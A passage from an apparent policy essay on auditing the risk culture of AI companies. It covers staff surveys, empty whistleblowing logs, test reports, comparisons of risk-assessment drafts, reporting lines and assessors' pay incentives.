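| Pay that does not reward understatement | Bonus rules, payroll, share awards, promotions | Whoever proposes and approves assessors' pay | Pay rises with launches or falls after an objection | Ending launch bonuses but rewarding launches through promotions |

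The auditor should choose the interviewees, preferably at random from a full staff list, as the inquiry at Commonwealth Bank did for its focus groups. Questions about particular events, such as "What happened the last time you wanted to delay a release?", work better than questions about culture in general because they are harder to answer with a slogan.

### The staff survey

Suppose 42 of a company's 60 risk staff answer an anonymous survey, and 34 of those 42 say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company reports this as 81%.

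The true share of people who are comfortable could be anywhere from 57% (34 of 60), if none of the 18 who did not reply are comfortable, to 87% (52 of 60), if all of them are. The survey doesn't show where in that range the true share lies, and people who distrust their employer have a good reason not to reply.

The range also helps with comparisons over time. Suppose that 50 people reply the next year and 40 of them are comfortable. The lowest possible share rises from 57% to 67%, so the company has better evidence than before, even though the headline figure falls slightly to 80%.

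Questions about comfort are vague. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, recommends asking whether people have ever decided not to raise a concern, and why. If 12 of the 42 say they kept quiet about a risk estimate last year, a board learns much more than it does from the 81%. Nowers and Terracol would also ask whether staff have experienced retaliation or seen a colleague suffer it. Answers about colleagues need careful interpretation because several people may describe the same case.

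Anonymity is hard to keep in a group this small. If all four members of the biosecurity team say they are afraid to speak up, a manager who sees the team's result knows what each of them answered. Leaving out the team's result may not help. If the company reports that 34 of all 42 respondents are comfortable speaking up, and 33 of the 38 outside biosecurity, anyone can work out that one of the four is comfortable. The company should publish no result for a very small group, and no pair of results that reveals one by subtraction. For figures on whistleblowing reports, Nowers and Terracol suggest ranges such as "1-3" instead of small exact numbers. Written comments are even riskier, because colleagues may recognise the incident or the writing style.

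The company shouldn't run the survey itself, although the EU Code allows it to. The board could hire an outside firm that keeps the raw answers and sends the results to the directors without letting executives edit them first. The firm can store the list of who replied separately from the answers, so it can send reminders without learning who said what. The board should sign the contract, because a firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to please whoever pays it.

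### What an empty log of concerns means

An empty log can mean no problems or no trust, and sometimes it simply means a small company.

NAVEX, which supplies Anthropic's reporting tool, found in *Building a Speak-Up Culture Employees Trust* that organisations receive a median of 2.36 reports a year per 100 employees if they also track reports made outside the main channels, and 1.06 if they do not. At these rates, 60 risk staff would make between 0.6 and 1.4 reports a year. If reports arrive independently of each other, the chance of a year with no reports is between 24% and 53%. The chance of three such years in a row is only between 1% and 15%, so they would be stronger evidence of a problem. The benchmark covers complaints of all kinds, so a log of safety concerns alone could stay empty for longer without anything being wrong.

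At a company with 3,000 employees, the same rates give 32 to 71 reports a year, so a log covering all complaints would almost never be empty by chance.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), the study of internal reports that AIWI cites, found that companies that were growing fast, or had weaker governance and internal controls, were less likely to use their whistleblowing systems actively, according to a passage quoted in Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. Leading AI companies are growing fast, so an auditor should be slow to treat a lack of reports as a good sign.

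Other figures help to tell the two explanations apart.

| Figure | Fits a healthy channel | Fits a lack of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Most staff can say where to report | Few can |
| Concerns that staff kept to themselves, from the survey | Hardly any | Many, because of fear or because reporting seemed pointless |
| Time to close a case | Weeks, with an explanation to the reporter | Many months, or a few days without any interviews |
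| Share upheld | Some, with written reasons for the rest | None over several years |
| Reporters' careers a year later | Much like those of similar colleagues | More bad reviews, transfers and departures |

If nobody has reported anything, only the first two rows have data. The second row is more useful, because staff may know where the channel is and still think using it is a waste of time. Nowers and Terracol call this sense of futility the main reason people do not speak up.

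The share of reports upheld needs the most careful interpretation. A low share may mean that staff report freely even when they have little evidence, which a company should want. Nowers and Terracol separate cases in which investigators found no wrongdoing from those in which they lacked the evidence to confirm it. If most cases end for lack of evidence, the auditor should check how thoroughly the investigators looked for it.

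What happens to the careers of staff who report concerns is the best test of whether the company protects them, but the numbers will usually be small. Suppose six people reported concerns at a company where 12% of staff leave each year, and two of the six have left a year later. Even if reporters left at the same rate as other staff, two or more of the six would leave within a year about 16% of the time. The departures alone are therefore weak evidence of retaliation, and the auditor has to read the six files and talk to all six people, including the two who left.

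An auditor who reads only the safety log may miss evidence held by another department. Nowers and Terracol note that many organisations send complaints of retaliation to a separate grievance system. If an employee complains that a manager has become hostile since the employee raised an objection, personnel staff might file the complaint under civility. Compliance Week's *World Whistleblower Day* reports that the median time to close such cases rose from 19 days in 2024 to 31 in 2025, and that compliance leaders give them lower priority.

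### Sending test reports

An auditor can also test a reporting channel by using it. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Harvard Business School professor Soltes sent reports of four cases of alleged misconduct to nearly 250 firms. According to ProMarket, about a fifth of the firms had obstacles such as disconnected phone lines or emails that bounced. At such a firm, the log of reports would be empty no matter how many problems staff had.

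An auditor could test an AI company's channel for raising concerns by submitting a report of a plausible but invented gap in a safety test. The auditor would then record how long the company took to acknowledge the report, who learned of it, whether it reached the directors and whether anyone tried to identify the sender.

An auditor could send similar reports in pairs, one anonymous and one from an employee who has agreed to help. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes research in which audit committee members found anonymous allegations less credible than identical ones from a named person, and often chose not to investigate them. The gap was widest when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations. California's anonymous channel could fail the same way even if every report reached the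 board on time.

Test reports waste investigators' time, and a false accusation against a real person would be unfair, so the report should name nobody. One director should know about the test in advance and be able to stop it. Staff should be told afterwards that tests take place, because they may feel tricked if they discover it themselves. Even with these precautions, a few tests show only whether the channel works for a modest problem reported by a stranger, and managers may behave differently when someone accuses one of them.

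### Comparing first drafts with final versions

An auditor can test independence most directly by collecting the first draft and final version of each risk assessment from the past year and having two readers mark every place where the stated risk changed. The readers should not know which version came first, so that their expectations don't influence what they mark.

Suppose they find 12 changes, of which 10 lower the stated risk and two raise it. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would be

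2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 2^12 = 158 / 4,096 ≈ 4%.

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways 10, 11 or all 12 changes can go down. Doubling the sum covers the equally uneven splits in the other direction.

Luck is unlikely to explain the lower estimates, but pressure from managers is only one of several other possible explanations. Engineers often add safeguards between the first draft and the release, and an honest assessor would then lower the estimate. A repeated test may have settled a doubt. Some assessors also start with a deliberately cautious draft. The edits may also not be independent. If one new filter led to six of them, they amount to a single decision, and the calculation overstates the evidence.

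The auditor should therefore read the record behind each change:

- What new evidence or safeguard appeared between the two versions, and does its date come before the edit?
- Who asked for the change, and did that person also answer for the launch date?
- Did the assessor agree, and does the assessor still say so in a private interview?
- Did the wording of the conclusion change more than the evidence did, for example from "not yet known" to "low"?

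Perhaps seven of the ten reductions followed a documented new test or filter. The other three are too few for a useful statistical test, but if the launch manager requested all of them on the day before a release, the board should hear about it.

A regulator that ran this comparison at ten companies would need to be careful about singling one out. Even if all ten were honest, a 4% chance of a false alarm at each would mean about a one in three chance that at least one showed a split this uneven by luck.

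The test can also miss the worst case, in which an assessor who has learned what the manager wants writes "low risk" in the first draft and nobody needs to change it. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the first draft with the raw test logs. If the employee's unclear result is in the logs but not in the draft, the pressure began before the assessor wrote the draft.

### Overruled objections, reporting lines and pay

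Comparing drafts shows how the text changed, but an objection can also be dismissed or ignored in a meeting. The auditor could pick several releases at random, collect every objection from comments, messages and minutes, and check whether the person deciding saw each one before the decision and whether anyone answered it. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests checking whether an independent party reviewed managers' overrides of controls, and whether one unit has more overrides than similar units.

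Some objections are wrong, so overruling one is not necessarily a fault. A company that rejected nine out of ten objections with written reasons may have a better risk culture than one that accepted ten objections about wording. An auditor could also ask the executives what assessment result would have made them delay the last launch. If they can't think of one, the assessment probably had little influence on the decision.

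An auditor needs to check reporting lines against practice. At Boeing, some engineers had new supervisors on paper but still answered to the old ones. The auditor can ask each assessor who wrote their last review, who could move them to another team and whose approval they needed to use computing time for a repeat test, then compare the answers with the organisation chart.

To check how assessors are paid, the auditor needs payroll records as well as the pay policy. Assessors' bonuses should not rise in quarters with a launch, and people who asked for delays should be paid about as much as colleagues in the same grade who did not. The Institute of Internal Auditors also counts preferred assignments and days off as incentives. The auditor has to ask about these because they don't appear on a payslip.

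An auditor can calculate how much a delay would reduce the value of an assessor's shares. If an assessor holds shares worth five years' pay and news of a delay would lower the share price by 2%, the delay would cost the assessor 0.1 years' pay. That is half as much as the launch bonus in the opening example, so abolishing the bonus would still leave a third of the combined financial incentive to avoid a delay.

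Exit interviews can reveal what current staff won't say, but the company usually conducts them when the leaver still wants a good reference. An auditor could interview former risk staff six to twelve months later and compare their answers with what they said in the exit interview. The company would have to release them in writing from their confidentiality terms for this purpose, and a refusal would also tell the auditor something.

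### Objections to measuring culture

Companies will learn to game any measure that matters to them. A manager who knows about the draft comparison can settle the conclusion by phone before anyone starts writing, and one whose bonus depends on the staff survey may pressure staff to give good answers. Choosing releases at random, changing the questions each year, and keeping these measures out of managers' bonuses would all help. Some gaming would even be welcome, since a company that pays its assessors a flat salary just to pass the audit has still made their pay independent. But the draft comparison will probably be most revealing the first time an auditor uses it.

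A more troubling objection is that audits make people guarded. If assessors expect an outsider to read their comments, they may stop writing down half-formed doubts, which are often the useful ones. Lawyers may encourage this, particularly at a company already being sued. The auditor can reduce the harm by reading only about finished releases, refusing to let managers use the findings for discipline, and following the Institute of Internal Auditors' advice to remove interviewees' names from working papers. The auditor can also measure the damage by counting comments per draft before and after audits begin. If the number falls sharply, the audit is doing harm and should change. The present arrangement has the same weakness, though, because a doubt that nobody writes down is unlikely to reach the board.

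People who say that culture can't be scored are right about a single total, because a mark of 62% would hide whether the problem was pay, fear or a weak board. The institute does not require ratings, or even a written report, and suggests that auditors might discuss culture with the board informally once a year. An auditor can also report a specific finding, such as that decision-makers never saw the objection in three of 12 releases, and directors can act on that. Such findings don't show whether people believe in a procedure, since they may follow it only because an auditor is watching. The informal approach also carries a risk, because the institute advises chief audit executives to preview the results with management before the board hears them, which gives executives a chance to ask for softer wording. The board should be able to see the version from before that meeting.

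Regulators may lack the people and the access to run all these tests themselves. As a rough guess, a full set at one company might take 120 working days: 50 for 25 interviews, 24 for the drafts of 12 assessments, and the rest for the survey, the channel, the pay records and the report. Ten companies would take 1,200 days, or more than five people working for a year. If independent auditors did the work and officials repeated a random fifth of it, as the researchers did in Gujarat, the regulator would need only about one person. This would work only if the companies did not choose their own auditors.

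Hiring would still take effort. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, the Code's drafters cited Britain's AI Security Institute as a model because it approaches candidates directly and pays far more than is usual in government. Culture audits also need people who have supervised banks or run focus groups, and AI companies are not trying to hire most of them.

Access is the harder problem, because the AI Office has no clear power to interview staff. But drafts, objections and bonus rules are documents, and under the Code the office can ask signatories for information about their key decisions and governance, so it could probably begin with the draft comparison. If a company says it doesn't keep first drafts, the office could ask it to start keeping them.
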